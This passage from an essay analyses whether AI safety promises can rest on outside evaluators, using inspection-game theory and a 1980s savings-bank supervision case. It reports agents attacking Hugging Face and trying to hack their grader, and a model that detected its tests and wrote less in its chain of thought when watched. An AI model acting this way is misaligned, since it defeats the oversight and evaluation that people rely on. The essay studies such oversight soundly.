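# Can AI safety promises rest on outside auditors? The credibility of external backstops

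## What an external safety backstop is and when a promise of one is credible

An external backstop is the outside auditing, monitoring or enforcement that a safety assurance relies on if a company's own safeguards fail. Government examiners who work on the premises of large banks have long served as one. AI developers have taken up the idea recently and mostly by choice. On 12 September 2026, the heads of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each promised to give outside assessors access close to that of their own employees.

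In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Most of his plan depends on coordination among companies and governments, but Anthropic committed on its own to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems, documents and staff. The team would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (roughly, whether models do what their developers intend) in the training process as well as in finished models. Amodei named METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, as the kind of team he had in mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators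 permanent access to the company*, added that the arrangement was to be permanent, that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, and that they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied on X the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same," according to the full post reprinted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He named no evaluator, date or terms of publication and said only that more would follow soon, which left room for disagreement about what he had promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of the pledge.

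### What embedded evaluators add

Companies could already support their safety claims with internal audits, in which one group of employees checks another. The auditors may be competent and honest, but they answer to the same management, which can overrule them or keep their findings inside the company.

The public can read a company's transparency reports, but the company writes them. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Publishing everything is not a good solution because, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.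 An evaluator with deep access can read what the public cannot and publish a reasoned conclusion about it.

One-off model testing gives outsiders a narrow role. They usually put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said in WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make the results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, added that results get noisier as testers move from a single model to a system and then to many interacting agents. Testing a finished model also comes too late for anything that goes wrong during development. One of Amodei's two stated reasons for his proposal was a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging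 Face, a repository of open-source AI software, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine the process that produced those agents. They can still use model tests, as long as someone also watches what happens between tests.

### Two promises, and two ways to break them

An outside audit depends on two promises that people tend to confuse. The company promises to give auditors access, hand over documents and not interfere with the conclusions. The auditor promises to send competent people, read what they receive and report what they find. Amodei and Altman made the company's promise, but they could not make the auditor's. Banking law generally requires both, since a bank must admit its examiners and the supervisory agency must examine it. A voluntary arrangement has to secure each promise separately, and a company can sincerely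 invite an auditor that has no one available to do the work.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why some promises fail to convince. He described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both men know he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. The kidnapper therefore can't rely on the promise, even though the victim badly needs him to. Schelling proposed changing what the promiser will want later, or taking the choice away from him. For example, the victim might confess a compromising secret that the kidnapper could reveal if the victim went to the police. A commitment is credible, then, when others have reason to expect that the promiser will be both willing and able to keep it when the time comes.

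An AI company's willingness to keep its safety promises comes under strain at predictable moments. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. It is good that OpenAI states this exception openly, but the exception still weakens its commitment.

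The September pledges ran into trouble within weeks over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications because they feared leaking trade secrets. Both companies disputed the account in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

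Schelling's remedies apply here. A public pledge puts the company's reputation at stake, a contract can give the evaluator a right to publish, and a statute removes the company's choice. Amodei asked from the start that governments require other frontier companies to have embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes them one of five principles for legislation.

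None of this helps when a checker is unable to keep its promise. Schelling's victim could certainly have kept quiet, and only his motives were in doubt, but a checker may be well motivated and still have too few people. Fining an evaluator for a missed audit will make it more eager to do the next one, but won't supply the trained staff it lacked.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident nearly became an example of this. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. If other work had called them away after the second day, they would have written their report from an incomplete record, even though OpenAI had let them in and they meant to do the job properly.

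### Five conditions

A backstop can protect people only if five conditions hold: admission, capacity, aim, honest reporting and consequence. In 2026, each of these failed or came under strain at least once.

Admission means that the checker can see the systems, documents and people that matter. A third party can block this access, as happened to Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models from the leading developers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. Washington lifted the block in October. Asked how durable the new access was, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

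Capacity is the skilled staff, time, computing power and money that a checker can put into the work. METR's team had six members when Anthropic admitted it in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their effort just keeping up with internal documents. Krell was predicting from his experience of security audits and had no measurements of METR's work, but his worry is reasonable. Demand from other developers makes the problem worse. The programme notes to ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* refer to METR's "monopoly on trust", and if every developer wants the same small group, none can have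 its full attention.

A well-staffed team can still look in the wrong place or use a method that misses the fault. Rodriguez recounts that in safety tests of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less when told that someone was reading its chain of thought (the written log of its reasoning). Good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, no matter how many testers there are.

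Honest reporting requires findings to reach the people who rely on them undistorted by company pressure or the checker's own caution. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. The researchers also edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their judgement calls also reflected a concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Evaluators who depend on invitations always have a reason to soften their reports, even if they falsify nothing.

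The last condition, consequence, is that a bad finding changes what the company does. In Rodriguez's account, OpenAI did take some safety measures, including pausing its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. But it released Astra even though the testers had told it they could not tell whether the model was safe.

### How the conditions combine

Suppose that each condition holds four times in five, and that the conditions hold or fail independently. The probability that all five hold is then

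0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If each of a backstop's five conditions held 80 per cent of the time, each would look fairly reliable, but the backstop would work only about one time in three. Making one condition certain would raise that only to 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. For the backstop to work half the time, each condition would have to hold about 87 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

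Treating the conditions as independent is also a simplification, and the real chance that all five hold could be higher or lower. Several conditions may share a cause, since managers who want the truth will tend to open the records, leave the report alone and act on it. If the five always held or failed together, all of them would hold 80 per cent of the time. But some conditions conflict. Wider admission strains capacity because, in Krell's words, "Employee-level access means employee-level volume." Tougher consequences give a company more reason to narrow admission, and auditors who fear losing admission can soften their reports. In the worst case, each condition fails in a different fifth of cases, so the five never hold at once. Even if each condition holds in four cases out of five, then, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent.

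The average may also overstate how well a backstop works when it is needed. A backstop matters only when the company's own safeguards have failed, which is likely to happen at difficult times, such as during a hurried launch or an incident that managers would prefer not to discuss. Auditors' access and honest reporting are probably least reliable at those times.

### How much reassurance a checker can give

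Amodei regards outside verification as the practical route to justified trust. The public cannot see inside AI companies, and the companies cannot publish everything, so outsiders have to check. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. He also thinks that companies will agree more easily on common standards when each can verify what the others do, and that they can start before legislatures act.

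A METR report of 5 November, separate from the embedded work, gives this view some support. Using internal data and staff interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also admitted, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

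Sceptics answer that a small, invited checker gives a company more reassurance than the checker can support. They object to the terms of the arrangement, because the companies choose their evaluators and control the access those evaluators need. Few object to outsiders looking, and Krell said he would rather have METR's team inside than not. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who is paying for the work.

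Misplaced reassurance could do harm if it displaces something stronger. In the White House accord of late September, six companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and according to WFAE the accord signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that two weeks later around 400 scientists called for such a body, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Amodei wants legislation as well. He and the sceptics differ mainly over how reassuring the voluntary stage should be.

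How much a clean report from outside evaluators should reassure someone depends heavily on four conditions: admission, capacity, aim and honest reporting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and then learns that its evaluators reported none. Such a problem comes to light only if all four conditions hold. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four hold 41 per cent of the time. If the evaluators raise no false alarms, their clean report should then lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent. If they could expose such a problem 90 per cent of the time, the same report would lower it to about 2 per cent.

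## Why scarce attention weakens a promise to audit

Those estimates took the company's conduct as given, but a company that knows how seldom anyone will check may behave worse. Game theorists study this response with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party keeps to a rule that it would profit from breaking. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, traces the first serious attempts at such models to arms control studies that a US government agency commissioned in the early 1960s. The same mathematics applies to tax returns, bus tickets and safety promises.

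### A game between a company and its auditor

Suppose an AI company has promised to run an expensive safety test before each release. Skipping the test gains the company *b* in time and money. If an auditor finds out, the company loses *F*, which covers fines, lost customers and any part of the gain it has to give back. An audit costs the auditor *c*, and catching a violation is worth *v* to the auditor. Assume that *F* is larger than *b*, *v* is larger than *c*, and (for now) an audit always finds a skipped test.

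| | Auditor audits | Auditor stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs the test | company 0, auditor −*c* | company 0, auditor 0 |
| Company skips the test | company *b* − *F*, auditor *v* − *c* | company *b*, auditor 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If the auditor always came, the company would run the test, so the auditor would find nothing and could save *c* by staying away. But if the auditor stayed away, the company would skip the test, which would give the auditor a reason to come back. The game is stable only when both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

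Let *p* be the probability of an audit. A company that skips the test expects *b* − *pF*, and a company that runs it gets 0. The two are equal when

*p* = *b*/*F*.

Let *q* be the probability that the company skips the test. An auditor who audits expects *qv* − *c*, against 0 for staying away, and these are equal when

*q* = *c*/*v*.

With *b* = 10, *F* = 50, *c* = 1 and *v* = 20, the auditor audits 20 per cent of the time and the company skips the test 5 per cent of the time. Avenhaus derives the same result for ticket checks on public transport. Inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare will equal the cost of a check divided by the fine. He reports that actual fares, fines and checks in Munich roughly fitted the first formula.

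Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to 100 halves the audit rate from 20 to 10 per cent, but the company still skips the test 5 per cent of the time because less frequent auditing offsets the higher penalty. Violations become rarer only if audits get cheaper or catching a violation becomes more valuable to the auditor.

Scarce attention therefore weakens the promise first by raising *c*. An auditor with many clients gives up work for the others whenever it audits this one, and *c* includes the value of that lost work. If this raises *c* from 1 to 4, the company skips the test 20 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. If *c* rises above *v*, the auditor never audits and the company always skips the test.

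### The capacity threshold

Real audits miss things. Let *d* be the probability that an audit finds a violation that is there. The threat of an audit deters the company only if

*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *b*.

If perfect audits would deter violations when carried out 20 per cent of the time, audits that find only half of violations have to be carried out 40 per cent of the time. If audits find fewer than one in five violations, even auditing every time is not enough. According to Rodriguez, Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, which is one reason to expect *d*, the share of violations that audits find, to be well below 1 for AI models.

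False alarms raise the required audit rate. If an audit wrongly accuses a compliant company with probability *α*, and the accusation harms the company as much as a true one would, running the test no longer fully protects it. The condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *α*) × *F* ≥ *b*. With *d* at 50 per cent and *α* at 10 per cent, the auditor needs to audit half the time.

So far the auditor could choose any audit rate. Here it has enough staff for only four audits a year, which it spreads at random over all the safety claims it has agreed to check. The company's gain from a violation is still 10, and the penalty is still 50.

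| Claims to check | Chance of an audit | Expected penalty, perfect audits | Expected penalty, audits that miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 10% | 5 | 2.5 |

With 20 claims and perfect audits, the expected penalty equals the gain, so the auditor barely deters violations. With 40 claims, a company that breaks its promise gains 10 and expects to lose only 5, so deterrence fails completely, even though the auditor does as many audits as before and does them equally well. In general, an auditor who can do *K* audits can protect at most *K* × *d* × *F*/*b* claims. In practice deterrence would fail more gradually, because companies differ in how much they gain from a violation, and those with the most to gain would break their promises first.

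*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) calls this situation a capacity trap. The inspector works at its maximum rate, but firms still violate because they rightly expect too little enforcement. The paper's threshold is *g*/[*d*(*g* + *f*)], where *g* is the firm's gain and *f* the fine. This matches the threshold above because a firm that loses its gain and pays a fine loses *g* + *f* in total, which equals *F*.

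The trap is hard to see from the auditor's results. With 40 claims and a violation behind every one, four perfect audits catch four violations and leave 36 undiscovered. With 20 claims, there are no violations, so the same four audits catch none. A funder who judged the two auditors by their catches would reward the one that had failed to prevent violations.

One obvious way to restore deterrence without hiring more staff is a bigger penalty. Doubling *F* to 100 would restore it at 40 claims, and a large enough penalty could make up for almost any shortage of auditors. But legal systems limit punishment. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020) note in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* that the US tax authority can audit under 1 per cent of returns a year, and that its penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax. At an audit rate of 1 per cent,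 deterrence by this arithmetic alone would require a total loss of 100 times the gain.

The auditor could also cover fewer claims. If it announces that it will choose all four audits from 20 particular claims, it deters violations of those 20 and gives up on the rest, which is better than spreading the audits across 40 claims and deterring nobody. Mark Kleiman, a public policy scholar who studied crime control, called this "targeted zero tolerance" and argued in *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) that it far outperforms "equal-opportunity" enforcement when resources are limited. An AI auditor who followed this advice would have to tell the public which safety claims nobody was checking.

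### An auditor who deters everyone finds nothing

In the first version of the game, the company skipped its test 5 per cent of the time. If the auditor could bind itself in advance to audit slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, whatever it found, the company would always do better by running the test. Violations would then fall to zero with almost the same number of audits. Theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents it as a natural fit for inspection problems.

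*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends the idea to an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over many periods. If the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the other side obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. This limit matters to a small audit team, because a company that knows the last audit of the year is over faces no risk of another until January.

A promise to audit at a set rate is hard to keep because its success removes the reason to continue. When every company complies, each audit takes attention and finds nothing, so an auditor gains by quietly skipping one. Companies that foresee this will not believe the announced rate.

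In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in fines worth only about half of what the inspectors cost. But if they checked every passenger, Avenhaus observes, everyone would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. The treasurer was leaving out the fares that people paid because inspectors might turn up. Some of the shortfall also arose because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. An AI evaluator collects no fines, but after several clean reports in a row its funders may also question whether it is worth the money, and its staff may prefer to work for a client with an emergency.

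Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied contracts in which the party who is supposed to audit cannot commit to doing it. Such a contract has to give one side a reason to comply and the other a reason to audit. He found that audits are more likely in this case than when the auditing party can commit. An auditor whose promise is not fully believed therefore has to do more audits, which is a problem for an organisation already short of staff.

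Contract theorists usually recommend the highest possible penalty and the most accurate possible audit. Pollrich (2015) shows that neither rule holds when the auditing party can't commit to auditing, because intermediate penalties and imperfect audits can make it easier to give that party a reason to audit. A reform aimed only at the company can therefore unintentionally weaken the auditor's motive, though this doesn't justify careless audits.

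One solution is to give the job to someone who wants to do it for its own sake. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considered a government that can make binding promises about totals but not about individual tax audits, because the public cannot verify how it allocates them. They showed that if this government delegates audit policy to a manager and pays the manager by a simple scheme based on those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to every detail.

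With the numbers above, suppose an outside body pays the auditor 1.5 for every audit it completes, whatever the audit finds. Each audit still costs 1, so the auditor gains 0.5 even when every company is honest, and has no reason to stop auditing. The company can work this out, so it runs its test. This applies Schelling's remedy, changing what the promiser will want later, to the auditor's promise instead of the company's.

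An auditor who is paid per audit can earn more by rushing. If rushed audits miss half of the violations they should catch, a 20 per cent audit rate yields an expected penalty of 5, and deterrence fails again. Whoever pays for the audits therefore has to check their quality as well as count them.

Delegation also fails if the company can win the auditor over. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not make such an auditor worth employing. They use this result to argue for independent external auditing, but an auditor whom the client chooses and pays is external only in a limited sense.

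### When violators crowd each other out

Many investigations begin with an alarm, such as an employee's complaint or an accident that outsiders notice. Investigators then know where to look, so they can use scarce staff much more efficiently than in random audits, as long as there are few alarms.

Suppose six companies face an auditor who can carry out one investigation a year. Each company gains 10 from a violation and loses 50 if it is investigated. A lone violator is certain to be investigated, so if five companies comply, the sixth does best to comply as well. But if all six violate, only one can be investigated. Each then expects a penalty of 50/6, or about 8.3, which is less than the gain of 10, so each does better to violate as long as the others do.

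Both outcomes are therefore stable, even though the companies, penalty and auditor are the same in each. The tipping point is at five violators, where the expected penalty is exactly 10. Which outcome occurs may depend on history, or on what each company believes about the others. Kleiman described offenders as finding "safety in numbers". An AI company that sees its rivals cutting corners has the same reason to feel safe.

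Kleiman and Kilmer showed in *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009) that a higher probability of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment that authorities inflict, by tipping a group from the bad outcome to the good one. In the example, the capacity for a second investigation would raise the expected penalty for six violators to 16.7. All six would then comply, and the auditor would not need to carry out either investigation. The extra capacity could even be temporary. Kleiman notes in a blog post about the work, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), that a short burst of enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips the group.

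The auditor can get the same result even if it can investigate only one company, by announcing an order of priority. It numbers the companies from one to six and promises that, if several violate, it will investigate the one with the lowest number. Company 1 now knows that it would be investigated if it violated, whatever the others do, so it complies. Company 2 can predict this and knows that it would be the lowest-numbered violator if it violated, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each company in turn, through company 6. Since every company complies, the bad outcome no longer occurs and the auditor investigates nobody.

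Chassang and colleagues proved that, in theory, one audit is enough to discipline any number of companies this way, but they also showed that the result is fragile. Suppose there are 100 companies and ten investigations, and one company in five cannot comply. Ten of the first 50 companies will then use up all ten investigations. Companies further down the list know they won't be investigated, so they don't comply. As a rule, only a share of the list equal to capacity divided by the rate of unavoidable failure will comply.

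Chassang and colleagues tested the idea with 800 online participants. Players in groups of ten owed points and could settle early at a discount or risk an audit. In each group, two players could not settle and the auditor could do two audits, so in theory nearly everyone else should have settled once they knew the order of priority. Among players who could settle, 47.7 per cent did so under random audits and 54.4 per cent when they knew their place in the queue. The figure rose to 66.6 per cent when players could also see their place move up as others settled. Priority helped, but the settlement rate stayed far below the 100 per cent that the theory predicted. The groups under random audits also did not split into very honest and very dishonest ones, so the experiment supports announced priority better than it supports the idea of two stable outcomes.

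In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) report a field trial with a similar result. They worked with a district of Lima, Peru, on 13,432 taxpayers who were late with their property taxes. The district could use garnishment, a slow legal process for taking money from a debtor's bank account, but could manage only about 400 orders a month. In one group, it threatened most debtors at once and later acted against some of them, as it usually did. In the other, it promised swift garnishment to the 400 debtors at the top of a ranking, gave them a deadline of about six weeks, and moved new people into the top group as others paid. The district garnished almost equally often in both groups (533 times under the new system and 531 under the old), but over five months it collected 9.2 per cent more from the group with priorities. The estimated gain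 was 7.5 per cent after correcting for a few large payments.

Announcing priorities also had a drawback in the Lima trial. Debtors in the lowest group, who learned that the city had no immediate plans for them, became slightly less likely to pay. A safety auditor that publishes its order of priority would likewise be telling some companies that they are unlikely to be audited soon.

A more serious obstacle to using announced priority with AI companies is that an auditor often cannot tell whether a company ran its safety test properly without doing an audit. The city knew what each person owed and could see who had paid without using any garnishments. An honest debtor therefore took up almost none of its capacity, and it could move on to the next one. An AI auditor that uses random audits to discipline one set of 20 claims must keep auditing those claims, and has no capacity left for the next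 20. Announced priority frees up capacity only where something easier than an audit, such as incident reports or protected whistleblowers, shows who has complied.

### When every company needs the auditor at once

There can also be too few auditors when nobody has deliberately done anything wrong. Suppose one team serves five companies, and each company has a 10 per cent chance of an urgent incident in any quarter. The team can handle one incident per quarter, and the average is half an incident, so the team seems to have twice the capacity it needs.

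If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a quarter is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The team therefore handles an average of 0.41 of the 0.5 incidents expected each quarter, so a company with an incident gets help about 82 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the incidents share a cause, so that either all five companies have an incident in the same quarter or none does. Each company still has a 10 per cent chance of an incident, and the average is still half an incident per quarter. But when incidents happen, the team can help only one of the five companies, so a company with an incident gets no help 80 per cent of the time.

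| | Incidents independent | All incidents together |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 18% unserved | 80% unserved |
| Two teams | 2% unserved | 60% unserved |

A second audit team nearly solves the problem if incidents are independent, but it helps much less if they happen at the same time. Average workload, the figure an auditor is most likely to publish, is the same in both cases.

AI companies may need help at the same time for several reasons. They may depend on the same software or suppliers, and an attack that works on one model may work on others. Competition can also bunch their releases, so several companies want an evaluation in the same few weeks. Nobody knows how strongly their emergencies correlate, and the true figure for one team presumably lies between 18 and 80 per cent.

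The shortage also weakens deterrence. A company tempted to skip a safeguard during an incident would expect a penalty of about 41 (82 per cent of 50) if incidents were independent. If all five companies were in trouble at once, which is when skipping a safeguard is most tempting, the expected penalty would drop to 10. That would only just cancel the gain, so any flaw in the audit would make skipping the safeguard worthwhile.

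### Testing the assumptions

All these results assume that the players know the numbers involved. In reality, an auditor can only guess what a company gains by breaking a promise, and the gain changes. If a rival's launch raises *b* from 10 to 20, the audit rate needed to deter violations rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and the auditor may not learn of the change until later.

The company also has to guess how likely an audit is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that a simple deterrence threshold requires an audit policy that the auditor has committed to and that others can observe. Without one, people respond to the audit rate they expect. A company that expects a 10 per cent chance of an audit will act on that figure even if the true chance is 20 per cent. Kapon and colleagues also repeat a warning from tax research that information may reduce compliance among people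 who had overestimated the risk of an audit. So an understaffed auditor may deter more by staying vague about its staffing, but the public needs to know the staffing to judge how far to trust the audits.

The model also makes the strong assumption that people calculate rationally. Kleiman thought this a poor description of many criminals, whom he called "reckless, impulsive, myopic and ill-informed", and he concluded that swift and predictable penalties usually deter more than severe and random ones. The model should fit companies better, because they have lawyers and plan ahead, but the person who decides to skip a test may be a manager facing a deadline, and the penalty may arrive after that manager has left. Other evidence suggests that the model is too pessimistic. Tax researchers have long found that people pay more tax than narrow self-interest would predict, and many AI developers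 would presumably run their safety tests even if no one ever checked. The model is most useful for the least scrupulous company in the group, or for a decent company under temporary pressure.

A penalty also has to exist. If *F* is smaller than *b*, a company will violate even when an audit is certain and perfect. Under a voluntary arrangement there may be no fine at all, and *F* then consists mostly of damage to the company's reputation, which depends on people learning what the auditor found. Let *r* be the probability that a damaging finding reaches them in a form they can understand. The condition for deterrence becomes

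*p* × *d* × *r* × *F* ≥ *b*.

If *d* and *r* are both 80 per cent, the audit rate needed in the original example rises from 20 to about 31 per cent. A company that negotiates a broad right to redact lowers *r*, so the auditor would need more staff to have the same effect.

The most important assumption for AI is that violations are deliberate. A threat can deter only people who know they are doing something wrong. Developers often do not fully understand their own models, and a company may sincerely report that a safeguard works when it does not. Avenhaus notes that passengers who forget their monthly tickets can be added to his model without changing its results much. But an undiscovered flaw in a powerful AI model, unlike a forgotten ticket, could do a great deal of harm whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

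An auditor that expects to find honest errors has a reason to keep looking even after it has deterred every deliberate violation. If an audit costs 1 and a catch is worth 20, audits cover their cost when at least 5 per cent of claims contain an error that the auditor values finding.

But catching errors takes far more audit capacity than deterring deliberate violations. In the example, four perfect audits a year over 20 claims are just enough to deter every deliberate violation, yet they miss four errors out of five. A larger penalty might push companies to search harder for their own mistakes, but it won't help with mistakes they don't know how to find. To catch half of those, the auditor would need to do ten perfect audits a year.

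## Supervisors short of staff and auditors paid by their clients

It is hard to measure how companies respond when their supervisors are short of staff. Supervisors may watch risky banks more closely, so a simple comparison could make supervision look like a cause of risk. A downturn can also make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time. Manela (2018) listed both problems in his comments on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, by the Federal Reserve economists Kandrac and Schlusche (2018). The paper avoids them by studying a regulator that lost its staff because its office moved to another city.

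### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings banks (also called savings and loans), which took deposits and lent mainly for homes. Examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington, checked the accounts for technical breaches but had no power to ask for corrections. Supervisors, who worked for the regional banks, visited savings banks, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed their directors to fix problems.

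In September 1983, the regional office that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, but Arkansas's delegation in Congress had blocked it until its influence faded. A government survey before the move found that the savings banks had no clear preference and that the only real advantage of moving was easier travel. The move therefore had nothing to do with how risky the savings banks were.

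Of the supervision division's 48 employees, 37 resigned rather than go, including the chief. Only two of the remaining 11 worked in the field. They divided the territory along the Red River and together supervised almost 500 savings banks. Later in the decade, regulators considered three savings banks per supervisor the normal maximum.

The examiners kept more of their staff, but the move disrupted their work too, and supervision stayed limited for about two years. Examinations per savings bank fell by 28 per cent in the following year, while the national average held steady. The real decline was larger, because many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day instead of several days. In fiscal year 1984, 43 per cent of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share.

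Kandrac and Schlusche compared savings banks in the Dallas district with savings banks elsewhere, before and after the move. They used only federally chartered ones, which faced the same rules everywhere. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and subsidiaries that could do business forbidden to the savings bank itself. Congress had recently given savings banks more freedom to make these investments, which few managers knew well. At the end of 1982, these investments made up 9.8 per cent of savings banks' assets in the district.

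| Comparison | Extra rise in risky share, no controls | Extra rise, all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas district against all others | 5.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Arkansas against Missouri | 9.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Texas against the rest of the district | 1.1 points (not significant) | −0.5 points (not significant) |

The figures are averages over the period after the move. By the end of 1985, the gap between the Dallas district and the others had passed 7 points. Comparing Arkansas with Missouri addresses the objection that an oil boom caused the rise, since neither state produced much oil. The Texas comparison shows that the state's notorious property lenders did not drive the result. Kandrac and Schlusche also found no significant change at commercial banks of similar size and business in the same places, which had different supervisors.

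The savings banks' own reports made them look safer as they were becoming riskier. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of assets relative to savings banks elsewhere. But they had padded it with accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets. An AI company's safety reports could mislead in the same way.

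By the mid-1980s, the average savings bank's capital, excluding intangible items, was below 1 per cent of its assets. A bank that had put an extra 7 per cent of its assets into risky loans could lose all its capital if a seventh of that extra lending went bad.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They extrapolated these numbers by applying the relationship between risky assets and failure in other districts to the extra risk in this one. The evidence from the savings banks that failed is more direct. Their failures cost about 30 percentage points more, as a share of the bank's assets, than comparable failures elsewhere. These banks were also about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing, which suggests that regulators were slow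 to close them.

In early 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection drive. Enforcement actions jumped, and staff made over 500 criminal referrals. The local savings banks stopped adding risk when the visitors arrived, even though the visitors had no prior knowledge of them. This fits Kleiman's argument that a short burst of enforcement can change behaviour, but the banks still had the risky loans they had already made.

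Of the five conditions, the resignations mainly weakened capacity. The law still admitted supervisors to every savings bank, and the rules were the same as elsewhere. The people who resigned took their experience with them, and they had also made savings banks correct their faults, so the consequence condition weakened too. The 28 per cent fall in examinations is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a 28 per cent staff cut would do. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the published version of the paper, attributes the results to the loss of supervision and examination together.

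*Bank Supervision*, a literature review by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), also concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk taking, although researchers agree less about its costs.

### Investigators with too many open cases

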